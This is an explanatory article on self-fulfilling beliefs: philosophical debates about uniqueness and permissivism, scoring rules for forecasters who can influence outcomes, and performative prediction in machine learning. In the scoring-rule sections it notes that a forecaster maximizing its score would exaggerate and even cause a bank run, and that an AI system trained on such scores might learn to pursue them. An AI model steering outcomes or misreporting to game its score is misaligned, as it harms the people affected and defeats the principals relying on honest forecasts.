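Velleman's argument also bears on the dispute over *uniqueness*, the view that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to a claim. *Permissivism* denies this. Permissivists often point to jurors who hear the same testimony and reach opposite verdicts, apparently without being unreasonable. *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* (Ross 2021) replies that the jurors may remember different things, or that one of them may have made a subtle mistake. Neither reply works for a single person who would be right whichever of two beliefs she held.

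Ross quotes an example of this kind from Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum. God convinces you that she is all-powerful and can read your mind. She then promises that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and that it will stay dry if you believe it won't rain. She doesn't say what will happen if you suspend judgement. Kopec and Titelbaum argue that either belief is justified because either would certainly be true. Their example avoids a complication in the millionaire's offer, where you get nothing unless you form the belief, so not having formed it yet is some evidence that you will stay poor. Having no belief yet about the rain in Canberra is not evidence for either kind of weather.

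Like Velleman, Raleigh relies on the principle that you may believe a claim if you know that your belief in it would be true, unless you have reason to distrust your own reasoning. But he prefers examples that don't need a god or a machine to make the belief true, because either may take a moment to act, and a belief about the present would be false until then. He uses what he calls *safespots*, claims that could be false but are bound to be true if you believe them.

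Raleigh considers an android that has just been switched on. All its beliefs are built in, including the correct belief that it has no other kind. It also knows that it can form new beliefs, and that forming the belief "I have at least one belief that is not built in" would make that belief true. Raleigh concludes that the android may either keep its present belief or adopt the opposite one.

The philosopher Andrew Reisner devised a number game with the same structure as the bank run. A computer reads a player's mind and shows a number on a screen. If the player believes that some particular number n will appear, the computer shows n/2 + 1 when n is zero or more, and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. If the player has no such belief, or more than one, it shows 16. The player knows all this. Only two predictions of a single number come true, 2 and −2. Reisner argues that the player ought to believe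 one of them. No evidence favours either, so he concludes that some reasons for belief do not come from evidence.

Selim Berker's seminar notes, *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017), raise several difficulties. First, the player can be right without choosing. If she believes only that an even number will appear, she has not predicted a particular number, so the computer shows 16, which is even. Berker also asks why the player must end up with a lasting belief. She might begin by suspending judgement, notice that this will produce 16, and so believe that 16 will appear. That belief would produce 9, and believing that 9 will appear would produce 5.5. Each correction halves her distance from 2, but she never reaches it this way.

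Defenders of uniqueness could say that the only rational response in Canberra is to suspend judgement. In *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, Jonathan Drake finds this hard to reconcile with one of the main reasons for believing in uniqueness, that truth matters to rationality. The more truth matters, the harder it is to explain why you should pass up a belief that is certain to be true.

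Ross concedes that the Canberra example refutes uniqueness as philosophers usually state it, so he restricts the view to beliefs whose accuracy does not depend on whether the person holds them. Defenders of uniqueness lose little by this restriction. They worried that rational belief would be arbitrary if the same evidence allowed opposite verdicts, and Ross thinks the Canberra case does not involve that kind of arbitrariness. Two jurors who disagree about a defendant's guilt cannot both be right, but in the Canberra case you will be right whether you believe it will rain or believe it will stay dry. Ross therefore keeps uniqueness for cases like the jurors' but accepts Velleman's conclusion that you may form either belief about the weather.

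A person may be permitted to hold either of two beliefs without being able to choose between them, as Raleigh points out. Antill argues that people can believe something only for reasons that seem to them to bear on its truth. The fact that you would enjoy being rich does not seem to show that you will be, so even if you accepted every other step of Velleman's argument, you might be unable to believe that you will be rich for that practical reason.

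### Holding a true belief and knowing what will happen

Paul Grice raised an earlier objection to such beliefs. He imagined that he would go to London only if he accepted that he would go. He pointed out that he could not accept this on good evidence, because he would get that evidence only by accepting it. The same reasoning seems to show that you should expect not to be a millionaire, since you don't yet believe that you will be one.

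Antill thinks this treats deliberation as a calculation from beliefs that are fixed at the outset, when the answer depends on how the deliberation ends. To work out whether you will be a millionaire, you have to work out whether you believe you will. But people normally find out what they believe about something by considering the thing itself. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window. So you are back to asking whether you will be a millionaire, and the two questions keep leading to each other. Antill concludes that the evidence does not support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgement.

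Velleman would take that gap as room to choose. Antill denies this in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), arguing that "aiming at truth" can mean either aiming to acquire a true belief or aiming to believe what is true. The two aims normally go together, because the only way to make sure your belief will be true is to find out the facts. In Canberra they don't, because you know that whatever you believe will be true but still don't know whether it will rain. If a friend planning a picnic asked you about the weather, "I'll be right whatever I think" would be no help. If believing something means settling whether it is so, a reason that leaves the question open cannot justify the belief.

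A supporter of Velleman could reply that there is nothing to find out in this case, because you settle the question by forming the belief. Antill partly agrees. In his dissertation, he distinguishes *pragmatic* reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief, from *optimistic* reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. Suppose farmers around Canberra badly need rain, and a stranger offers you $100 to believe it will stay dry. The money is a pragmatic reason to believe in dry weather, and the drought is an optimistic reason to believe in rain. Antill argues that only the drought can justify your belief, because you are in effect deciding whether it will rain, and the proper way to decide what will happen is to ask what would be best. He thinks you ought to believe whatever would be best if true, and that not doing so is an *epistemic* failing.

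This gives the climber a reason to be confident. It also fits ordinary decisions well, since people decide to visit a sick friend because the visit would do some good, not because it would be pleasant to believe that they will visit. But it is hard to see why breaking the rule would be an epistemic failing. Someone who ignored the farmers and believed the weather would be dry would be right, would know why, and would have made no error in reasoning about the evidence. Her mistake would be callously letting the crops die. Antill's rule can tell people which true belief to prefer only because it depends on what would be good as well as what would be accurate.

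Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, denies that epistemic rationality governs how people form self-fulfilling beliefs. On this view, being rational means tracking truths that do not depend on the mind, so the Canberra case does not count against uniqueness. Muralidharan argues that self-fulfilling cases differ from ordinary ones in how they feel, in the norms that guide people, and in how the beliefs relate to the evidence.

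"Independent of the mind" presumably has to mean independent of the particular belief, since people can have rational and irrational beliefs about their own moods. Even this condition may exclude too much. Many beliefs slightly affect their own truth, as optimism may have done in Tenney and colleagues' tests, but a volunteer who expected a perfect score after a poor practice test would still have been irrational. It would be more plausible to exempt a belief from epistemic rules only when it and its opposite would each come true if held. Even with that change, Muralidharan's position doesn't conflict with James's, since if no rule of epistemic rationality applies to the climber's belief, none forbids her to be confident because she wants to live.

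### The toothbrush

The Canberra example makes Velleman's principle look harmless, because neither kind of weather is unlikely to begin with. Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, tests the principle on a very unlikely claim. In the example, you usually replace your toothbrush on a regular schedule, and the next replacement is a month away, so you have strong evidence that you will use your current one again. You also know that if you firmly believed you would never use it again, you would throw it away, and the belief would come true. Velleman's principle therefore permits you to believe that you will never use it again. Almost everyone would call this belief irrational.

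Marxen, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, argues that the principle also conflicts with another that many philosophers accept. The two principles are:

- If it is rational to believe a claim, it is also rational to believe that either that claim or some other claim is true.
- If a claim would be likely to be true if you believed it, it is rational to believe it.

The first principle seems obvious. If it is rational to believe that a train leaves at nine, it is rational to believe that it leaves at nine or ten. The toothbrush example shows how the two principles can conflict. By the second, it is rational to believe that you will never use your toothbrush again. By the first, it is then rational to believe that either you will never use it again or there is a crocodile in your bath. But if you believed only this either-or claim, you would have no reason to throw the toothbrush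 away, so you would go on using it, and there would be no crocodile. Together, the two principles make it rational to hold a belief that is probably false now and would probably still be false if you held it.

Reisner's game creates an even sharper conflict. A player who believes that 2 will appear is certain to be right. If she believes only that 2 or −2 will appear, she has not predicted a particular number, so the computer shows 16 and she is wrong.

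Marxen concludes that we must give up the second principle. A defender of that principle could instead limit the first one. Adding an alternative is normally safe because the original claim is just as true whether you believe it or only the weaker one. In these cases, however, the original claim is true only because you believe it, so a defender could say that you may believe the either-or claim along with the original but not instead of it, just as a traveller may board a train with a ticket but not without one. This reply requires restricting a very natural rule of inference, but it shows that the conflict alone does not force us to give up the second principle. Silva (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs: A Defence*, also maintains that at least some self-fulfilling beliefs are rational to form and hold without strong evidence.

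Marxen's other argument is stronger. It starts from the premise that if it is rational to believe something, it should be rational to act as if it were probably true. Marxen describes Friedrich, whose workdays are rarely terrible. When one is, it is almost always because he became convinced it would be, which depressed him. After a terrible day, he needs to see his therapist during the next day's lunch break. Tomorrow he is due to have lunch with his in-laws, who would expect an expensive present if he cancelled.

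Friedrich feels fine, and there is only a 5% chance that today will go badly. Marxen supposes that the day would have a 99% chance of being terrible if Friedrich came to believe that it would be, and a 96% chance of not being terrible if he came to believe that it wouldn't. He would be slightly more likely to be right if he held the gloomy belief, so a theory that evaluates each belief only by its expected accuracy favours it. But if that belief were rational, it should also be rational for him to cancel lunch and buy the present, and cancelling would be absurd when a bad day is so unlikely.

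Nothing in Friedrich's present situation supports either the belief or the cancellation. A defender might correctly reply that cancelling would become sensible once he formed the belief, but he is asking what to believe and do now. The case makes it very hard to maintain that a belief is rational merely because it would be true if held.

Marxen says only that Kopec and Titelbaum need a better reason for their conclusion than the fact that either belief would be true. This leaves open whether people may sometimes believe either of two self-fulfilling claims. Marxen's examples concern claims that are improbable at the outset, but rain and dry weather in Canberra need not be improbable.

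### Truths that become false when believed

Suppose it is raining on an island at night and nobody has noticed. The claim "It is raining and nobody believes that it is" is then true. But if you came to believe it, you would believe that it was raining, so the second half would be false. Roy Sorensen called such claims *blindspots*. You can suppose or hope that one is true, but you cannot believe it and be right. Raleigh also gives Sorensen's example from economics, the hypothesis that share prices already reflect all relevant information, which is true only if a fair number of investors disbelieve it.

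In 2007, Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi used blindspots to attack a strong form of the normative truth aim, which says that if you consider a claim, you ought to believe it if and only if it is true. The claim about the island is true, so under this rule you ought to believe it. But you cannot comply, because once you believe the claim it becomes false, and the rule no longer requires you to believe it.

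The obvious remedy is to require only that people have no false beliefs, without also requiring them to believe every truth they consider. You can satisfy this weaker rule on the island by not believing the claim. But it gives no guidance in Canberra, because believing it will rain, believing it will be dry and suspending judgement would all satisfy it. The stronger rule at least counts against suspending judgement there, since you would fail to believe a truth whatever the weather did.

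Blindspots are also a problem for critics of self-fulfilling belief. Suppose a reliable machine reports that it is raining and that you have not yet formed any belief about the rain. You have excellent evidence for both claims, but you know that if you believed them both, the second would be false. Raleigh argues that if rationality depended only on what the evidence shows about the world as it is, you would be permitted to believe the report. It seems wrong to permit this, which is a problem for Marxen's statement that whether a claim would be true if believed is "epistemically irrelevant".

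A more moderate requirement is that a belief is rational only if the evidence supports it now and would still support it once you held it. This avoids both kinds of mistake. It rules out the belief about the toothbrush because the evidence is against it now, and the belief in the machine's report because the evidence would be against it afterwards. But in Canberra your evidence favours neither kind of weather, so you would have to suspend judgement and give up a true belief that you could easily have had, which Drake thinks nobody who cares about truth should do.

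In some situations, there is no stable belief to choose. In a variant of Reisner's game, the computer shows n + 1 if the player believes that n will appear, and 16 otherwise. Every prediction of a particular number is wrong by one. The proof that a self-consistent forecast must exist does not apply, because the numbers have no upper limit. Berker is inclined to think it is fine for the player to have no stable belief about what will appear. Konek and Levinstein, who accept that a person can be irrational whatever she believes, would presumably disagree.

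### When someone already holds the belief

Most of this disagreement is about whether to form the belief. Suppose Rita already believes it will rain in Canberra, knows that she believes it, and trusts God's promise. She now has excellent evidence of rain. Velleman's supporters think she may keep her belief, and Marxen should agree, because rain is now likely on her evidence. Antill agrees that a person who knows she holds a self-fulfilling belief has good evidence for it. It is less clear what Muralidharan's view implies. If rationality concerned only truths that don't depend on the belief, Rita's belief would not be rational even now, which is hard to accept when she can correctly explain why it will rain.

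Rita's case also doesn't conflict with uniqueness. Suppose Dora received the same promise on another occasion and believed it would stay dry. Each knows what she herself believes, so they have different evidence. A conflict could arise only before a person has formed either belief.

The two sides disagree about whether Rita may change her mind. She knows that if she came to believe in dry weather, that belief would also be true, so by Raleigh's principle she may still adopt it. Berker's notes suggest that a player in Reisner's game who comes to believe in 2 loses her reason to believe in −2. But −2 would still appear if she switched to believing in it, so anyone who relies on Raleigh's principle has to explain why this fact mattered before but doesn't now. On Marxen's view there is nothing to explain, because Rita's evidence supports rain and believing in dry weather would go against it.

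That answer seems harsh when the belief is miserable. Suppose Friedrich wakes up and, for no good reason, becomes convinced that the day will be terrible. By ten o'clock he is depressed, and he knows from his records that such days end badly. The belief was irrational when he formed it, but his evidence now supports it, and he would be sensible to call his therapist and cancel lunch. Velleman's principle would let him adopt a more cheerful belief if he could be sure that doing so would make the day go well. Marxen's view does not allow that, but it does allow him to go for a walk or ring a friend because he wants to feel better. If that works, he will have evidence that the day is improving and can change his belief on that basis.

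## Scoring a forecaster who can move the outcome

An editor who hires a forecaster needs to know which report will earn the forecaster the most, but doesn't need to settle what people may believe about self-fulfilling claims. A proper scoring rule is supposed to make the honest report earn the most, but this guarantee has always depended on a condition. Boeken and colleagues quote it from John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules, which assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast.

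A forecaster whose reports can start a bank run does not meet this condition. The expected quadratic score has the same two parts as it did for Alice and Bob, with f(p) as the chance:

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes unpredictability. A forecaster who can influence the outcome can reduce both penalties, but may have to misstate the outcome's probability to reduce the second. The *performative optimum* is the report with the best expected score, taking into account the report's effect on the outcome.

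### A small exaggeration that pays

Suppose the reaction function is a straight line,

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

where p* is the self-consistent forecast and the slope α is the number of points by which the chance moves for each point of the forecast. Let p* be 60% and α be 0.25.

If the forecaster reports 61% instead of 60%, the chance rises to 60.25%. The report is then 0.75 percentage points too high, which adds 0.0075², or about 0.00006, to the first penalty. But the outcome also becomes slightly easier to predict, which lowers the second penalty by about 0.0005, nine times as much. Further exaggeration brings smaller net gains, because the first penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reduction in the second grows roughly in proportion to it.

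To find the best report, multiply out the two penalties, which gives an expected score of −p² + 2p·f(p) − f(p). Here f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, so the score is

−0.5p² + 0.65p − 0.45,

which is highest at p = 0.65.

| Report | Chance of a run | Inaccuracy penalty | Unpredictability penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 65% | 61.25% | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | −0.2388 |
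| 70% | 62.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2344 | −0.2400 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | −0.3000 |

If α is 0.5, the p² terms cancel and the expected score is 0.1p − 0.3, which is highest at p = 1. The forecaster therefore scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 80%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a general solution for straight lines. Without any extra penalty for misreporting, and for slopes below 0.5, it puts the best report at

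p* + α(p* − ½)/(1 − 2α),

or at 0% or 100% if the formula goes past them. The table keeps p* at 60%.

| Slope α | Best report | Chance of a run | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62.1% | 60.3% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 8 |

The overstatement shrinks again at high slopes because the report cannot go above 100%, while the chance moves closer to 100%. The distortion is small at a slope of 0.15, which is about the largest that Tenney and colleagues' results suggested for confidence before a test.

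### The forecaster's stake

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who reports a 60% chance of a run on the bank scores −0.16 if the run happens and −0.36 if it does not. The forecaster is therefore 0.2 points better off if there is a run. This difference is the forecaster's *stake* in the event. For a reported probability p, the stake is 2p − 1, which is positive above 50%, negative below 50%, and zero at exactly 50%.

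The stake explains which way forecasters will err. When forecasts tend to fulfil themselves, a forecaster at 60% wants a run and overstates its probability, while one at 40% wants a quiet week and understates it. When forecasts tend to defeat themselves, the errors reverse. If the slope is −0.25 and p* is 60%, the best report is 58.3%, because understating the danger raises it to 60.4%. Chan found the same reversal in simulations where confident forecasts pulled the chance back towards 50%. The economist who forecasts a wheat glut has no reason to misreport, but only because the one self-consistent forecast in that example happens to be 50%, where the forecaster has no stake. That forecast also has the best score.

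Chan also considers fining forecasters for misreporting. In the example with a slope of 0.25, an expected fine equal to the squared distance between the report and 60% lowers the best report from 65% to 61.7%. A larger fine moves the best report closer to 60%, but no finite fine moves it all the way. The auditor would also have to know that the honest answer was 60%, and an auditor who knew that would have little need for a forecaster.

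Forecasters with a stake in the outcome may also influence it by means other than the forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward sabotage. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied payments to workers who forecast their own behaviour, such as whether they will take a photograph by day or at night. A worker's plan, rather than the forecast, fixes the probabilities, so for any given plan, a strictly proper scoring rule still makes it best to report them truthfully.

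The worker still gains by being predictable. In one example, she plans to work by day if it is sunny (a 70% chance), work at night if it rains (10%), and toss a coin if it is cloudy (20%), so she forecasts an 80% chance of working by day. Because this forecast pays her more if she does work by day, she does better to skip the coin toss and work by day if it is cloudy. If she always does this, her chance of working by day rises to 90%. She can change her plan and report the new probability honestly, whereas the newspaper's forecaster can make a run more likely only by changing the report.

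### The bank run, scored

None of the bank's three self-consistent forecasts has the best score. If the newspaper prints 100%, the chance of a run is 94.6%. The inaccuracy penalty is then 0.054², or 0.003, and the unpredictability penalty is 0.946 × 0.054, or 0.051.

| Report | Chance of a run | Inaccuracy penalty | Unpredictability penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | −0.081 |
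| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.001 | 0.067 | −0.068 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | −0.054 |

The forecaster gets the best quadratic score by reporting that a run is certain. The best-scoring reassuring report puts the chance of a run at about 3%, and would have left the actual chance at about 8%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore wreck the bank to gain 0.024 points.

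That margin depends on the shape of the invented curve, whose top is closer to 100% than its bottom is to 0%. On a mirror-image curve, the forecaster would get the best score from a report that leads to a quiet week. Switching to the logarithmic score does not help the depositors on the original curve. A report of 100% then carries an infinite penalty if no run happens, but the best report is still about 97%, which makes the chance of a run about 94%.

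### Why the best report is almost never honest

Oesterheld and colleagues show that these are not freak cases. Write g(p) for the forecaster's stake after reporting p, and g′(p) for the rate at which the stake grows as the report rises. Suppose a forecaster is already overstating the chance and considers going a little further. The extra inaccuracy costs g′(p)(p − f(p)) per unit of exaggeration. The chance also rises at the rate f′(p), the slope of the reaction function, and each unit of chance is worth g(p) to the forecaster. At the best report these balance, so

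p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, so the error is the slope times the report's distance from 50%. In the first example, that is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which matches the table.

If the best report is also self-consistent, the left side is zero, so either the slope or the stake must be zero at exactly that report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of this is zero for a smooth reaction function drawn at random, under mild conditions on how it is drawn. This is because a random curve in a plane will almost never pass through a point chosen in advance. The theorem does not imply that the error is large, and it does not cover forecasts of complete certainty. If printing 100% made a run certain, that report would be honest and earn a perfect score.

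Oesterheld and colleagues also show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any forecast short of certainty, they construct a reaction function with a slope below 1 on which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet another report scores better. They begin with a case like Bob's leap, where every forecast comes true. There, the rule gives some other forecast a better expected score than the chosen one. They then tilt the line slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is exactly right. The better-scoring forecast is now a little inaccurate, but if the tilt is small enough, it keeps most of its advantage.

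In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) traces a related impossibility theorem to the fact that some outcomes are easier to forecast than others. A forecaster who can influence the outcome may score better by steering it towards one that is easy to forecast than by forecasting correctly. The problem remains even if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each way people might respond.

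### How wrong it can be

The balancing equation also limits the error, meaning the gap between the report and the resulting chance. Under the quadratic score, a report is never more than 50 points from 50%, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. With a slope of 0.25, the error is at most 12.5 points. It reaches that limit when the self-consistent forecast is about 83.3%, where the best report is 100% and the resulting chance is 87.5%. The logarithmic score has a lower limit, about 0.22 times the slope, or 5.6 points here.

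A report can be nearly accurate but far from the self-consistent forecast. If the steepest slope, L, is below 1, the distance between the two is at most the error divided by 1 − L. When L is 0.5, the distance can be up to twice the error, but as L approaches 1 the limit becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a reaction function like the following:

- For forecasts up to 80%, the chance is 2.4% plus 0.97 times the forecast.
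- For forecasts above 80%, the chance stays at 80%.

The only self-consistent forecast of a run on the bank is 80%. But if the forecaster reports 0%, the chance of a run falls to 2.4%. Under the quadratic score, 0% is the best report, with an expected score of −0.024 compared with −0.16 for the honest report of 80%. An editor who checked the forecaster's record would see a small error and have no idea how much the forecast had changed the chance of a run.

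To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under the quadratic score. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that the five outcomes would have if the forecaster announced that one as certain. A forecast that split its probability among several outcomes produced the corresponding weighted average of those probabilities. They generated 1,000 of these reaction functions and stopped 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes, leaving 948.

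| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best report to the resulting chances | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the best report to the self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. The mean error is about as large as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven, which gives a distance of 0.099. The error tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence. It was even more strongly associated with how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal probability. The idea of a stake would suggest this, since a forecaster who rates all outcomes equally likely does not benefit from any particular one.

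The simulations are better evidence that large errors are possible than of how common they would be, because random linear functions are not a sample of how depositors, voters or patients react. Oesterheld and colleagues' figures imply that the steepest slope averaged about 0.56, well above the rough slopes from the optimism experiments. The simulated forecaster also knows the reaction function exactly, makes one forecast at a time and aims only for the best score. Real forecasters may not know enough to exploit their influence, though one who publishes thousands of forecasts might gain more influence than any single forecast suggests. The simulations also don't test whether an AI system trained with such a score would learn to pursue it.

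### Nearly honest reports, at a price

The error depends on g(p)/g′(p), so it shrinks when the stake g(p) is small relative to its growth rate g′(p). A strictly proper rule must give people who report higher probabilities a larger stake in the event, so the stake cannot be zero everywhere, but it can grow very fast. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with a stake of e^(Kp), where the designer chooses K. This stake grows at the rate K·e^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K for every report. The error is therefore at most L/K, and the designer can make it as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

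The bank's reaction function has a steepest slope of about 1.25, so setting K to 125 keeps the error within one percentage point. The best report is then 91.3%, and the chance of a run is 90.8%. But the same small misreport now lowers the expected score about a billion times as much when the chance is 67% as when it is 50%. No one could sensibly pay a human expert this way, because some questions would put fortunes at stake and others fractions of a penny. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the penalties for error were large.

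Any scoring rule that guarantees near-honest forecasts for two outcomes needs a stake that grows exponentially along the probability scale, even if nobody ever forecasts anything close to certainty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this using steep, downward-sloping reaction functions, each with its self-consistent forecast at a different point on the scale. If the steepest slope is 1, keeping the forecaster close to all of these points requires the stake to grow by at least half over every stretch twice as wide as the permitted error, on at least one side of 50%. With a permitted error of half a percentage point, there are 25 such stretches between 50% and 75%. If the growth is on that side, the stake at 75% must be at least 1.5^25, or about 25,000, times the stake at 50%.

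With three or more outcomes, even very high stakes may not make a forecaster report honestly. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and an honest forecaster's expected score varies across it like height on a map. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function in which moving the report along a contour line moves the actual chances uphill. The forecaster's expected score rises because the chances have moved uphill and falls because the report no longer matches them. Where the contour bends only slightly, the loss is small compared with the gain. Raising the stakes multiplies both equally, so it doesn't help.

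For any given amount of influence, therefore, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below some minimum. When influence is slight, the minimum established by the proof is only about 0.013 times the slope, measured as a straight-line distance. That is far too small to explain the errors in the simulations, which came from using the quadratic score. No proper scoring rule is perfect for three outcomes, but some could still be much better than the usual ones.

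### Honest, but not indifferent

The exponential rule made the bank's forecaster nearly honest, but it still led the forecaster to report a 91.3% chance of a run, which made a run likely. Under this rule, the forecaster always scores higher if a run happens, so among self-consistent forecasts it always favours the highest. Applying the same rule to the probability of no run makes it favour the lowest.

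| Scoring rule | Best report of a run | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 100% | 94.6% |
| Exponential, with a stake in a run | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Exponential, with a stake in no run | 9.5% | 9.8% |

Both exponential rules are proper and keep the error below one point, but the choice between them determines whether the bank is likely to survive. A designer who knew which outcome was good could choose the rule that favors it, but would then be using the forecaster to bring about that outcome.

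No strictly proper rule is neutral among all self-consistent forecasts. Under any such rule, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the chance of the event, curves upwards, so each point lies below a straight line joining points on either side of it. A self-consistent forecast that lies between two others therefore scores worse than at least one of them. No strictly proper rule can make 60% the best of the bank's three self-consistent forecasts, and at most two forecasts can tie. Heitzig's founder could accurately forecast a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success. The quadratic score ranks 80% last and ties the other two, although one means likely failure and the other likely success.

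The upward bend is hard to give up because it also rewards forecasters for finding things out. Suppose half of all towns have a 10% chance of a bank run and half have a 90% chance, regardless of what anyone publishes. A forecaster who can tell the towns apart has an average quadratic score of −0.09, while one who reports 50% everywhere has −0.25. The scoring rule rewards the first forecaster for knowing more, but when forecasts have influence, it also rewards a forecaster for *making* the towns more predictable.

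Some proposed remedies change how the forecaster learns, what it forecasts or whom it competes with. Boeken and colleagues suggest a change to the score itself, which is to keep the penalty for inaccuracy and drop the one for unpredictability. The difficulty is that nobody observes the chance f(p) directly. A single run or quiet week cannot show whether 60% was the right figure, so the scorer needs at least two independent outcomes produced by the same forecast. If r is the proportion of n such cases in which the event happens, the penalty is

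(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second part corrects for luck in a small sample. Suppose two similar banks each receive a forecast of 60%, and each then has a 60% chance of a run. The penalty is 0.16 if both suffer runs, 0.36 if neither does, and −0.24 if exactly one does. These results have probabilities of 36%, 16% and 48%, so the average penalty is zero, as it should be for an accurate forecast. If the forecaster exaggerates by reporting 65% and the resulting chance is 61.25%, the average penalty is 0.0014, and the forecaster no longer gains anything in return.

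This method makes self-consistent forecasts optimal whenever they exist, but it has drawbacks. It requires pairs of identical banks, which don't exist in practice, and two runs in the same town would hardly be independent. If the scorer instead pools all the towns that received the same forecast, a forecaster who reports 50% everywhere does as well as one who can tell the safe towns from the dangerous ones. Also, under the original bank's reaction function, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an average penalty of zero, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to either start or avoid a run.

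## Performative prediction in machine learning

A bank that uses a machine-learning model to assess loan applications makes thousands of predictions with the same rule, and using that rule can change how applicants behave and whether they repay. If the model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Other applicants learn what improves their ratings and close credit lines before they apply. Eventually the model fits the bank's newest data poorly, so the bank retrains it.

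Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which founded the field of that name. They asked whether repeated retraining settles on one model, and whether that model is any good.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which are written together as θ. Let D(θ) be the data that the bank collects once it uses model θ. The *distribution map* D is the counterpart of the reaction function for a whole population, and it allows people's recorded features to change as well as their outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both changes with a hospital model that identifies patients likely to return soon after discharge. Patients' outcomes change if follow-up care keeps them well, and their features change if they exaggerate their symptoms to get that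 care.

A *loss* is a score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that result from using it. A model is *performatively stable* if no other available model has a lower average loss on those data, so retraining on them leaves it unchanged. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. Each coin carries a label, +1 or −1. For a coin labelled +1, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the chance of heads is

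0.5 + μ + εθ,

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Coins labelled −1 are the mirror image. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both set to 0.2, the results for a coin labelled +1 are as follows.

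| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the chance of heads exactly. The optimal model overstates it by almost seven points but has a lower loss. This is the same case as the exaggerating forecaster above, with a self-consistent forecast of 75% and a slope of 0.2.

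Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in risk into *learning* (fitting the present data better) and *steering* (moving the data to where prediction is easier). Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one raises the risk on the present data by 0.0069. But the new forecast also shifts the coin, which lowers the risk by 0.0111, for a net reduction of 0.0042. A developer who looks only at the present data sees the increase in risk but misses the larger reduction from steering.

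Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never give anyone grounds to replace it, although another model might do better on the different data it would produce. A developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once, but to confirm that it is optimal would have to know how the world would react to every alternative.

### Why retraining can settle down

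Suppose the first coin model always forecasts 50%. Coins labelled +1 then come up heads 70% of the time, so the developer retrains the model to forecast 70%. That raises the chance of heads to 74%, the next model forecasts 74%, and the chance becomes 74.8%. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%. A developer who began with the optimal forecast of 83.3% would observe 76.7% heads, retrain the model to forecast 76.7%, then 75.3%, and so lose the advantage of the optimal forecast.

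Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under conditions on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units. The measure is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were heaps of soil.
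- *Strong convexity*, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. The slope of the curve rises by at least γ for each unit of movement, so the curve is a bowl with a single lowest point and no flat bottom.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much that slope can change when the data change. One unit of change in the data alters it by at most β. The full condition also limits how fast the slope changes as the parameters change.

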